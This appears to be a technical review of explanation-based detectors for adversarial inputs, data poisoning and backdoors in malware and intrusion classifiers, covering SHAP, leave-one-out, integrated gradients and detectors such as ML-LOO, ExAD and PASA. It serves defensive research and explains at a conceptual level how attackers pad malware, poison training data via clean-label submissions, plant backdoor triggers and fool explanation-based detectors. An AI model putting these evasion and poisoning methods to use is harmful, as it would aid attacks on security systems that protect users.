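# Using Explanations to Detect Backdoors, Poisoning and Adversarial Inputs in Malware and Intrusion Classifiers

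## Security classifiers, explanations and three kinds of manipulation

Antivirus products and network monitors have to judge far more files and connections than people could review, so they now use machine learning for much of that work. A security classifier is a model that labels a file, an app or a piece of network traffic as malicious or benign. Most compute a score and compare it with a threshold, but the larger ones give no reasons for the score. Explanation methods provide some of this missing information by listing how much each property of the input raised or lowered the score for a single verdict.

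People have mostly used such lists to understand alarms. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review article), Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and found that 58% of the work they classified supports people who use a model's output, such as malware analysts. A smaller line of research uses the lists themselves to detect attacks. An attacker who disguises a malicious file, plants samples in the training data or hides a rule inside the model can get the verdict they want, but the reasons behind that verdict may still look odd. How useful this is depends on whether the oddness appears reliably and whether it persists when the attacker knows that someone is looking for it.

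### From a file to a verdict

A model takes a program as a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and someone has to decide what those numbers measure. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) is a public dataset covering 1.1 million Windows programs. Its published code reads each file without running it and extracts eight groups of raw features, including header fields, imported functions, counts of text strings and a flag for a digital signature. The code then converts these features into 2,351 numbers. There is no limit to how many different functions programs might import, so a hash function assigns each name to one of 1,024 bins. Several names can share a bin, so an explanation that points to a bin does not always identify a single function.

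Anderson and Roth's baseline model combines 100 decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.871, it detects about 93% of the malware and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of the benign files. They call the dataset relatively easy because they labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) updated the dataset in *EMBER2024*, which has 3.2 million files in six formats and represents each file as a vector of 2,568 numbers. The older format is still in use, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes it as both a common benchmark and a standard feature definition.

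*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) plays the same role for Android apps. The researchers collected 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, and recorded only whether each app contains each of about 545,000 strings (permissions, function calls, network addresses). Their model is linear, so an app's score is the sum of the weights of the features it contains, and those weights directly explain the score. For FakeInstaller, a malware family that runs up charges by sending premium text messages, the call that sends a text has the largest weight, 1.12, followed by the matching permission at 0.84.

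Intrusion detectors usually work on flows. A flow records the ports, protocol, duration and number of bytes of one exchange between two machines. CTU-13, from the Stratosphere Laboratory in Prague, holds thirteen captures of real traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), with a label on every flow. The captures date from 2011, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *CTU 13*. The "background" label covers traffic whose nature nobody knows for sure, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Datasets Overview* (2015). CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, holds five days of traffic that its makers staged on a test network in July 2017, mixing ordinary use with attacks such as password guessing, denial of service and port scans.

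### Attribution

An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, saying how much each feature pushed the model's output up or down. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, another review of the same type, give a port scan as an example, in which an attacker tries one port after another to see what answers. An analyst would trust the model's alarm if the high scores went to a large number of connections, their short duration and the low rate of successful logins. (The same review found that attribution methods disagree a good deal about what mattered in a given verdict.)

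Leave-one-out (LOO) is the simplest method. Mask one feature, run the model again and see how far the output falls. Write $f(x)$ for the output on input $x$, and $x_{(i)}$ for the same input with feature $i$ set to a reference value such as 0. Then, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, define it,

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{(i)}).$$

In their version, $f$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted.

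Leave-one-out (LOO) gives misleading scores when features are redundant. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a file has suspicious property A or suspicious property B, and 0 otherwise. If a file has both, masking either one alone leaves the output at 1. LOO therefore scores both features zero, even though together they determine the output.

SHAP avoids this by asking about every combination. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for splitting a joint payoff among players. Let $F$ be the set of all features and let $v(S)$ be the output that one would expect knowing only the features in the set $S$. Then

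$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If the features are revealed one at a time, the formula gives the change in expected output when feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. In the A-or-B example, with unknown features set to 0, whichever property is revealed first gets the full credit, so each gets one half on average.

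Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that this is the only additive attribution with three properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model makes that feature matter more. The proof takes $v$ as given, so someone still has to choose what "not knowing" a feature means, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this choice has consequences. A common shortcut fills the unknown features with values from the training data, as if the features were independent. The number of combinations doubles with each new feature, so nobody evaluates the general formula directly for a vector the size of EMBER's. Practical versions sample combinations or use the model's structure.

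Integrated gradients (IG) takes a different route. The gradient says how fast the output changes as one feature changes slightly, but at a single point it can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, and the feature seems irrelevant even though it did all the work. Their remedy is to start from a baseline input $x'$, such as all zeros, walk in a straight line to the actual input $x$ and add up the gradients on the way:

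$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, this gives the feature the correct score of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. IG needs a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network, which limits its use in security work. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, with a gradient of zero everywhere between them, so IG does not suit EMBER's baseline model, while SHAP and LOO do.

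IG and SHAP share a property called completeness: the scores add up to the change in output between the reference point and the actual input. For IG,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

For SHAP, the reference output is the model's average output. LOO does not guarantee completeness, as the two zeros above show. Completeness matters for detection because if an attacker lowers the score by three points, those three points have to appear somewhere in the list.

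### A toy malware scorer

A four-feature linear model is enough to show what the defenses look for:

score = −1 + 2 (packed) + 1.5 (injection call) − 1 (valid signature) − 0.5 (benign strings, in hundreds)

"Packed" means that the file stores the program's code in compressed or scrambled form. The "injection call" is a request to write code into another program's memory. "Benign strings" are pieces of text typical of legitimate software. The first three features are 0 or 1, and a score above zero means malicious. Across all files, the features average 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the average score is −1.35.

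For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP formula collapses to weight times distance from the average, $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$. (Lundberg and Lee's printed version uses the model's constant, here −1, as the starting point. The sums only balance in general if one starts from the average score.)

A malicious file that is packed, contains the injection call, has no signature and carries 100 benign strings scores 2.0. Padding it with text until it has 700 strings lowers the score to −1.0 and changes the verdict to benign. The last row of the table shows a small program with none of the four features, which also scores −1.0.

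| SHAP values | Packed | Injection call | Signature | Benign strings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, 100 strings | 1.6 | 1.35 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Same malware, 700 strings | 1.6 | 1.35 | 0.4 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Bare harmless program | −0.4 | −0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The scores alone do not distinguish the last two rows. Their SHAP values also have the same sum, 0.35, as completeness requires. But the harmless program's sum comes from four small values, while the padded malware still has strong evidence of malice, which one very large value cancels. The absolute SHAP values add up to 6.35 for the padded malware and 1.45 for the harmless program. The defenses look for this anomaly. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that image classifiers' attributions were more widely scattered for altered images than for untouched ones.

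The toy example makes the idea look better than it is. Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but not how they are divided among features, so an attacker with ten benign-looking features to use could get −0.3 from each and leave no term that stands out. In a model like Drebin, a feature is either present or absent and can never contribute more than its own weight, so the attacker may have to spread the cancelling across features anyway. Some legitimate software would also trigger the alarm, since a commercial installer can be packed, call unusual functions and contain a lot of text.

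The attributions also depend on the choice of reference. IG with an all-zero baseline would give the padded strings −3.5 instead of −3.0. It would give the missing signature zero, whereas SHAP counts its absence as mild evidence of malice.

### What an attacker can actually change

Removing the injection call would lower the score by 1.5, but the malware presumably needs that call to work. The attacker instead pads the file with text that nothing reads, which doesn't change how the malware runs.

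*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, apps and traffic, from the feature space, which contains the vectors that represent them. A feature mapping turns each object into its vector, but for software there is usually no way to reverse the mapping. Even if a vector fools the model, there may be no working program that produces it. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) identifies this gap as the reason such attacks are much harder on malware than in many other fields.

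Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a realistic change:

- The attacker must have a way to make it, and in software it is often possible to add things but not to remove them.
- The program must still do what it did before.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Changes also affect features that the attacker did not mean to touch. In EMBER's format, for example, extra text raises the string count but also changes the file size and the distribution of byte values.

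All this favors the defender somewhat, because an attacker who cannot remove the incriminating features has to outweigh them, which produces the pattern in the table. It also calls for care in reading experiments. A researcher who edits feature vectors directly may be testing a detector on programs that could not exist, and its success rate on those is weak evidence of how it would do on real ones.

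### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The padded file is an example of evasion. The other two kinds of manipulation happen earlier and leave the defender with different things to examine.

| | When the attacker acts | What the defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | After training, when the input arrives | One input and its attribution |
| Poisoning | Before or during training | The training set |
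| Backdoor | During training, and again when the input arrives | The finished model, sometimes the training set, and any input that carries the trigger |

In evasion, the attacker leaves the model itself unchanged and alters an input so that the model misjudges it. The altered input is called an adversarial input. Research attacks usually search for the best change by mathematical optimization, but real attackers may use simpler methods. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a case study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had relied on simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

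Poisoning means placing manipulated samples in the training data to change what the model learns. The first known poisoning attack, which NIST dates to 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Some poisoning degrades the whole model, which the defender can usually detect from ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes how the model classifies a few chosen samples and barely changes those figures.

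Checking labels does not reveal clean-label poisoning, because the manipulated samples are correctly labeled. The attack suits the malware industry, where anyone can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus engines then label them. Joyce and colleagues, for example, labeled a file benign if no engine flagged it on a rescan at least 30 days after it first appeared. An attacker in that setting cannot control the labels, but can still poison the data by submitting harmless files that share an unusual pattern. These files will be correctly labeled benign, and a model that trains on enough of them may learn that the pattern itself means benign.

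That learned association is a backdoor, a rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. Planting it through the training data is one form of poisoning, and it differs from the others because the attacker must later supply an input that contains the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. A supplier who trains the model for someone else can also plant the rule directly, and the buyer then has no training set to search.

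Suppose the toy scorer had picked up a fifth term that adds −5 to the score of any file containing one odd section name. Almost no file contains the name, so the feature's average is close to zero. The unpadded malware still scores 2.0 without the name, but −3.0 with it. Accuracy tests on normal files don't reveal the term, and neither do attributions, because the fifth feature's attribution is about zero on each of those files. An attribution explains a single input, so it can expose the −5 only on a file that contains the section name, which is the trigger. A defender who has only the model and clean files must first find some way to guess the trigger.

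### Measuring a detector

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of manipulated items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of untouched items it flags. For an ordinary malware classifier, these are the shares of malicious and benign items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Papers on attacks also report an attack success rate, which is the share of triggered or altered malicious samples that the model classifies as benign.

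To summarize a detector's performance without fixing a threshold, researchers plot its true-positive rate against its false-positive rate across all thresholds and take the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen untouched one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

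In security the false positive rate tends to matter most, because nearly everything is harmless. Suppose a company scans a million benign files and 100 malicious ones a day with EMBER's baseline model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model catches 98 of the 100 and raises 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. At 0.1%, it catches 93 and raises 1,000 false alarms, so about one in twelve is real. Analysts already face this problem. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025), which uses alerts from a university's security team in Tallinn, states that only a tiny fraction of the alerts from typical intrusion detection systems deserve a closer look.

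The acceptable false positive rate depends on the setting. Arp and colleagues considered 1% acceptable for Drebin because the average American smartphone had 41 apps in 2012, so its owner would rarely see a false alarm. Joyce and colleagues write that many malware detection tasks need rates below 0.1%. Detecting manipulation is harder still because only some malicious files are disguised. If 10 of the company's 100 malicious files were disguised, a detector that caught all ten at a 1% false positive rate would still raise the same 10,000 false alarms.

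A high AUC can hide this. A detector that ranks every manipulated file below 1% of the untouched files and above the other 99% has an AUC of 0.99, but catches no manipulated files at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The problem also occurs in real data. Joyce and colleagues set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine had initially missed, and mixed them with the 303,000 benign files in their test set. Their classifier's AUC was 0.954, but its area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure that accounts for how many of the alarms are correct, was 0.572.

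## Training a detector on attribution patterns

In the toy example, summing the absolute SHAP values was enough to detect the padded malware. With thousands of features, nobody knows in advance which statistic will work. The alternative is to collect normal and manipulated inputs, explain the classifier's decision on each, and train a second model to tell the two sets of explanations apart.

Researchers have mostly tested this approach on images. Any small change to the pixels still gives a valid image, so standard attack software can generate thousands of adversarial inputs. Adversarial malware is harder to generate because small changes can break the program, and good results on images may not carry over.

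### Building the detector

The supervised version has four steps:

1. Take inputs that the classifier gets right, and run known attacks to produce altered versions that it gets wrong.
2. Compute an attribution vector for every input, altered or not.
3. Label each vector "clean" or "attacked" and train a second model, the detector, to separate them.
4. In use, explain each new verdict, pass the attribution vector to the detector, and block the input or send it to an analyst if the detector flags it.

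For malware, the last step applies only to files that the classifier labels benign, because it has already caught any disguised file it labels malicious. This saves little work, since nearly every file is benign.

The attacks in these studies differ mainly in what kind of change they keep small. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) moves every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error, and PGD (projected gradient descent) repeats this in smaller steps. Both limit the largest change to any one pixel. C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner) and DeepFool try to minimize the total change, measured as Euclidean distance. JSMA (the Jacobian-based saliency map attack) changes few pixels but may change them a lot.

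In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) built a detector of this kind for two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and one for MNIST (handwritten digits). They computed SHAP values for the neurons in the last layer before the output, rather than for the pixels, because those neurons represent high-level features. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 such neurons, and each gets one SHAP value for each of the ten classes, so an image's "signature" is a list of 640 numbers. For MNIST, the list has 1,280.

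Fidel and colleagues reason that wheels and windows are robust evidence for an automobile, because a small change to the pixels cannot remove them. A network also learns faint patterns that predict the class well but that a small change can reverse. An attack should therefore alter the faint patterns and leave the robust ones, so the explanation should mix evidence for two classes. In an example that fits this reasoning, normal automobiles had five distinctive rows in their signatures, and cats had a characteristic cluster. An automobile that an attack had turned into a "cat" kept two of the five rows and gained part of the cat cluster. Fidel and colleagues call this interpretation speculative, but a similar mixture appeared in the padded malware, which kept its evidence of malice next to the new evidence of harmlessness.

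The attack, distance measure and settings were chosen at random for each image to make the training set varied. For CIFAR-10, the training set had 19,463 normal and 10,134 altered images. The detector was a small neural network with three hidden layers. It reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. At a false positive rate of 5%, it had a high true positive rate for most attacks, but that false positive rate would be far too high for a malware scanner.

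### Measuring dispersion

ML-LOO, the detector by Yang and colleagues, needs much less from each attribution vector. It uses leave-one-out scores and reduces them to a single number for how widely they spread, the interquartile range:

$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi) = Q(0.75) - Q(0.25).$$

Here $Q(p)$ is the smallest value such that at least a share $p$ of the scores lie at or below it. The IQR is thus the width of the middle half of the scores. With eight scores, it is the sixth smallest minus the second smallest, as in these invented lists:

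| | LOO scores, sorted | Q(0.25) | Q(0.75) | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Altered image | −0.20, −0.12, −0.05, 0.01, 0.06, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The model's output for the original image depends on one feature and hardly changes when any other is masked, whereas masking almost any feature of the altered image changes the output. Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push inputs into an unstable region of the model, near the boundary between two classes.

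The original's one large score does not affect its IQR, which would still be 0.03 if that score were 0.90. This makes the IQR stable on images but less suitable for malware, where the disguise may be a single large score. In a vector the size of EMBER's, a single cancelling term would barely change the IQR.

The IQR is even less useful with Drebin's format. LOO with a reference value of 0 gives a score of zero to every string that an app does not contain, and an app contains only a tiny share of the 545,000 strings. Both quartiles, and therefore the IQR, are zero whether or not someone has disguised the app. A defender would have to compute the IQR over only the strings that are present, or use the standard deviation, which Yang and colleagues found only slightly worse than the IQR on images.

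LOO also needs one extra run of the model per feature, or 2,351 runs for each file in EMBER's format.

The IQR of the output alone works only near the decision boundary. If an attacker pushes an input further, until the model is confident in the wrong answer, the IQR stops being informative. The full method therefore also computes LOO scores for neurons in the middle layers (the "ML" stands for "multi-layer"). This takes no extra runs, since each masked image passes through those layers anyway. A logistic regression then combines the IQRs from the different neurons. Training it requires attacked examples, and the researchers used 1,000 altered images and their 1,000 originals for each attack.

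On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet image classifier, ML-LOO caught 86% of C&W images, 96% of PGD images and 82% of FGSM images at a 1% false positive rate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and with a different network, its AUC for C&W images was still 0.958, but it caught only 7% of them at the same false positive rate.

### Combining several explanation methods

If a detector relies on one explanation method, an attacker has only that method to fool. Fidel and colleagues left such attacks to future work and said they would be hard to build because the SHAP computation is not differentiable. Two other groups used several explanation methods at once to try to make these attacks harder.

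*Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes X-Ensemble, which uses four explanation methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two pass the output backward through the network, layer by layer, under modified rules. For each method, a separate neural network uses the explanation to classify the image as clean, attacked with a limit on the largest pixel change, or attacked with a limit on the total change. A fifth network makes the same classification from the raw image. A random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees, combines the five answers.

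The raw-image network is a control for measuring how much the explanations add. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10 they add nothing, since the raw image alone gives an AUC of 1.00. Against DeepFool and one version of C&W, the raw image gives 0.83 and 0.86, and the full ensemble gives 0.98 for both. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, the raw image never falls below 0.96. The choice of explanation method also matters. On CIFAR-10, the integrated-gradients network did worse than the raw-image network on five of the eight attacks and better on two. An explanation is computed from the model and the input, so it can make a manipulation easier to see, but it can also lose information from the input.

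All these figures are for an attacker who has the classifier but does not know about the defense. Attackers without the classifier have to build their inputs against a substitute model. The ensemble's AUC on CIFAR-10 for such inputs was about 0.8 against DeepFool, C&W and a similar attack, counting only the inputs that also fooled the real classifier.

X-Ensemble also tries to repair the inputs it flags. The highest-scoring pixels in an altered image are likely the ones the attacker changed. In a small test, setting the top 5% of them to zero cut the success of three attacks from 100% to about 65%. In the full system, which adds random noise to the suspicious pixels, accuracy on FGSM images from CIFAR-10 rose from 24% to 55%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86% to 82%.

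*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses five explanation methods and trains a separate detector for each combination of method and class, which makes 50 detectors for a ten-class problem. The researchers rejected a sixth method, the plain gradient, because it performed too badly in validation. The system flags an image if any of the five detectors for the predicted class flags it. This rule only works if each detector rarely raises a false alarm. In the version that learns from attacked images, the five together wrongly flagged between 0.90% and 1.08% of clean images on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They caught 98% to 100% of the altered images from each of six attacks. The researchers tested 100 images per attack, so a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%.

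Both groups then attacked their own explanations. Vardhan and colleagues further altered images that already fooled the classifier, so that one method's explanation resembled that of a normal image. The detector for that method mostly failed. When the target was "gradient times input", its detector caught only 19% of the images.

Attacking one attribution method also weakened the detectors for similar methods, but not those for different ones. The detector for guided backpropagation caught only 18% of the images from an attack on layer-wise relevance propagation, while the detectors for the three methods that propagate the output backward still caught more than 85% of the images from attacks on the two gradient methods. The ensemble flags an image if any one detector does, so it still caught between 89% and 99.7% of the attack images, depending on which method was attacked.

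The researchers also tried and failed to fool all five methods together. In one attempt, the optimization made little progress and often ran out of memory, partly because each method needed its own settings. This failure is weak evidence of safety, and Vardhan and colleagues expect that more sophisticated attacks are possible.

Wang and colleagues attacked the five networks one at a time. Attacks on the integrated-gradients network succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as for the raw-image network. Between 26% and 45% of the images also got past the random forest. Only about 10% of those also fooled the classifier, which the researchers take as a sign that fooling both is very hard. But they aimed these images at a detector, and did not report an attack optimized against the classifier and the ensemble together.

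An ensemble of explanation methods also helps only if the attacker cannot change the model. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), which also proposes combining methods, reports that attacks that change the network's weights transfer to all the explanation methods considered. A supplier who trains the model can make such changes.

### Attacks missing from the training data

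A supervised detector learns what the attacks in its training set do to explanations, and a real attacker is free to do something else. Yang and colleagues tested this by training ML-LOO on C&W images alone and running it on images from five other attacks. The table gives the share of altered CIFAR-10 images that it caught at a false positive rate of 1%. (The Boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients.)

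| Attack in the test | Trained on the same attack | Trained on C&W only | AUC when trained on C&W only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 92% | 82% | 0.994 |
| DeepFool | 89% | 72% | 0.992 |
| JSMA | 46% | 45% | 0.984 |
| PGD, mixed strengths | 60% | 21% | 0.879 |
| FGSM | 82% | 4% | 0.796 |

(For PGD, the researchers appear to have used images of mixed attack strength, because a rival detector's figures match those from their separate test on such images. The 60% comes from that test.)

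They conclude that detectors trained on C&W can detect unknown attacks. That holds for Boundary, DeepFool and JSMA. The detector is of little use against FGSM because it misses 96 of 100 images at a tolerable false alarm rate, even though its AUC is well above chance.

A detector can miss most examples of an attack it was trained on if the attack's settings change. The C&W attack has a parameter for how confident the model should be in the wrong answer. When Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on a range of higher settings and tested it on the lowest, it caught 12% of the adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate. It caught 86% in the main experiment, where it had trained on what appear to be the same kind of low-confidence images.

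Wang and colleagues found an even sharper split when they trained one version of their ensemble on FGSM alone and another on DeepFool alone. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM version separated PGD images perfectly but had an AUC of 0.49 on C&W, no better than chance. The DeepFool version scored 0.97 or more on C&W and between 0.39 and 0.50 on PGD. Each version worked on the attack that limits the same kind of change as its training attack and failed on the one that limits a different kind. Training on both FGSM and DeepFool gave an AUC of at least 0.98 on all of these attacks and 0.83 on a single-pixel attack, which belongs to neither group.

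Fidel and colleagues report results that look better. When they left out one combination of attack and distance measure at a time and trained on the rest, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.965, almost the same as before. This test is easier, though, because the training set could still include attacks similar to the missing one. For example, it could include PGD with one distance measure when PGD with another was left out.

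ExAD faced a harder test because it was trained on only one form of C&W, yet its detection rate was at least 86% on every other attack. The size of the changes may explain part of the difference, since larger changes probably affect an explanation more noticeably. Vardhan and colleagues allowed their repeated-step attacks to change each pixel by up to 0.3, while the strongest PGD setting in ML-LOO's mixed-strength test was about 0.03.

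Classifying attacks by the kind of small change they make is not relevant to malware, because a malware attacker doesn't need to hide changes from the human eye. The attacker can add 600 strings, or as much other content as the file format allows. If a detector were trained only on image-style perturbations of feature vectors, every real disguised program would be a type of attack it had not seen. To train it properly, a defender would need varied examples of disguised programs that still run.

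A detector can also depend on known attacks if its settings must be tuned to each one. AmI ("Attacks Meet Interpretability", 2018) detects altered photos of faces by strengthening the neurons that respond to features such as eyes and noses, and checking whether the classification changes. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, could reproduce its published detection rates only by choosing a different value of one parameter for almost every attack. With the default value, AmI caught 19% of the altered images from one attack, instead of the published 97%. The original test set contained no clean images. When Ma and Ye set the parameter low enough to catch the images from the C&W attack that the default had missed, AmI flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the classifier had classified correctly.

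### Learning only from clean explanations

One way around the problem is to train an autoencoder only on explanations of clean inputs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. It should rebuild explanations of clean inputs well and unusual explanations badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the suspicion score.

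Vardhan and colleagues built a second version of ExAD in this way. It caught 99% to 100% of the images from each of the six attacks. Its false positive rate was 0.62% to 0.85%, slightly lower than that of the version trained on attacks. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) also reports good results across several attacks on MNIST, using one set of such networks trained without adversarial images.

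These detectors require no assumptions about the attacker's method, but they flag any unfamiliar explanation as suspicious. This rule is reasonable for handwritten digits. Software and network traffic, however, keep changing for benign reasons, so a new version of a popular program could also produce an unfamiliar explanation and be flagged.

### A detector for internet-of-things traffic

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied the clean-only approach to security data. They merged the first 15 files of CIC-IoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from a test network of 105 real devices, such as sensors and smart appliances, under 33 attacks. They grouped all the attacks into one malicious class. Their intrusion detector is a neural network that classifies flows as benign or malicious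 using 39 features, such as packet sizes, protocols and counts of control flags.

For each flow they compute the SHAP values of the 39 features and call the result a fingerprint. An autoencoder $A$ learns to rebuild the fingerprints $z$ of clean flows, and the suspicion score is the squared error

$$s(x) = \lVert z - A(z) \rVert^2.$$

They set the alarm threshold at 0.02, which 99% of the clean validation samples stay below. To test the detector, they altered flows with FGSM, PGD and DeepFool and mixed 10,000 altered samples from each attack with 10,000 clean ones. They compared the detector with a model they describe as adversarially trained, meaning its training included altered inputs.

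| | SHAP detector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 clean samples | 45 | 265 |
| Missed FGSM samples, of 10,000 | 52 | 1,023 |
| Missed PGD samples, of 10,000 | 0 | 790 |
| Missed DeepFool samples, of 10,000 | 96 | 3,351 |

The AUC is above 0.998 for all three attacks. Taken at face value, these figures are among the best for any detector of this kind. But a false positive rate of 0.45% means 4,500 false alarms per million flows.

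The baseline is hard to interpret because the paper describes it in one place as trained on FGSM examples and in another as an autoencoder trained only on clean data. Sharma and colleagues also do not report the control that Wang and colleagues used, a detector of the same design on the raw features. Without that control, one cannot tell whether the SHAP step helps or the altered flows would look just as anomalous in the raw features.

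The paper's table of average SHAP values has identical columns for FGSM and DeepFool across all 39 features. Two different attacks should not produce identical values, so one column is probably a mistake. The fingerprint formula also covers only flows labeled malicious. If the clean test samples come from the same set, all 45 false alarms are on ordinary attack traffic. The autoencoder might then also flag benign flows, whose SHAP values should mostly have the opposite sign, and the test would not reveal it.

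The biggest doubt is whether any device could send a flow with the attacks' feature values, which Sharma and colleagues do not report checking. They altered feature vectors rather than traffic, and the only limit they describe is on the size of the change. Many of the 39 features depend on one another. For example, the standard deviation and variance of the packet sizes are separate features, although the variance is the square of the standard deviation. An attack that shifts each feature by its own gradient will usually break these relationships.

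The SHAP values are consistent with this worry. The time between packets ranked 33rd in importance for clean flows and 2nd after FGSM. The feature for Telnet, an old remote-login protocol, rose from 37th to 10th after PGD. An attacker can change the timing of packets fairly easily, but cannot make a connection slightly more like Telnet. The autoencoder may have learned to recognize vectors that no real flow could produce, which is much easier than recognizing adversarial traffic that an attacker could actually send.

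SHAP can shift credit between overlapping features. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) added exact copies of features to Windows malware data, and credit moved from the originals to the copies. A retrained classifier that divides credit differently between two overlapping features could therefore produce fingerprints absent from the autoencoder's training data, even without an attack.

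Sharma and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the intrusion classifier. But all three attacks optimize only against that classifier, not the autoencoder, so the miss rates apply only to an attacker who does not know that anyone is checking the explanations.

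## Testing how attributions react to noise and masking

An autoencoder trained on clean explanations compares each new explanation with those of other inputs. A detector can instead compare an input with a slightly altered copy of itself, running the classifier on both and measuring how much the output and the attributions change. If these changes stay within some range for nearly all clean inputs, an input that falls outside the range is suspicious. In principle, a defender can learn the range from clean data alone.

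### Adding noise

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, disturb the input with random noise and test the method on both images and network traffic. (The name stands for "prediction and attribution sensitivity analysis".) PASA measures the output through the logits, which are the raw class scores that a neural network computes before turning them into probabilities. For the attributions it uses integrated gradients. It works as follows:

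1. Add normally distributed random noise to every feature of the input $x$ to get a noisy copy $x'$. The standard deviation is a fixed fraction of the gap between the largest and smallest values in $x$.
2. Compute the logits $Z$ for both versions and add up the absolute changes: $\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x') - Z(x) \rVert_1$.
3. Do the same for the attributions, with the same baseline $u$ both times: $\delta_2 = \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x', u) - \mathrm{IG}(x, u) \rVert_1$.
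4. Compute both numbers for 5,000 clean inputs, and set a threshold for each that a chosen share of held-out clean inputs, such as 1%, would fail.
5. Compare the two numbers for each new input with the thresholds.

Suppose an input has logits of 3.0 and −1.0, and its noisy copy has 2.6 and −0.8. Then $\delta_1$ is 0.6. If the attributions for the first class go from (2.0, 0.8, 0.2) to (1.4, 1.0, 0.2), $\delta_2$ is 0.8.

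Attributions for attacked inputs can react more or less than those for clean inputs, depending on the data. They reacted more on MNIST but generally less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). Bhusal and colleagues suggest that clean photographs lie close to the boundaries between classes, so noise affects them a lot, while an attack pushes an image far into a region where the output barely changes. A defender who sets a single threshold has to know which side of it is suspicious, and can't learn that from clean data. Flagging both extremes would avoid this problem, but the allowed false alarms would then have to be split between them.

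Choosing the noise level raises a similar problem. Bhusal and colleagues tried several levels and kept the one that best detected attacks in a validation set, so only the thresholds were set using clean data alone. The chosen noise fraction ranged from 0.0005 for network traffic to 0.35 for ImageNet. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* had already warned that methods that transform the input may work only on a particular dataset.

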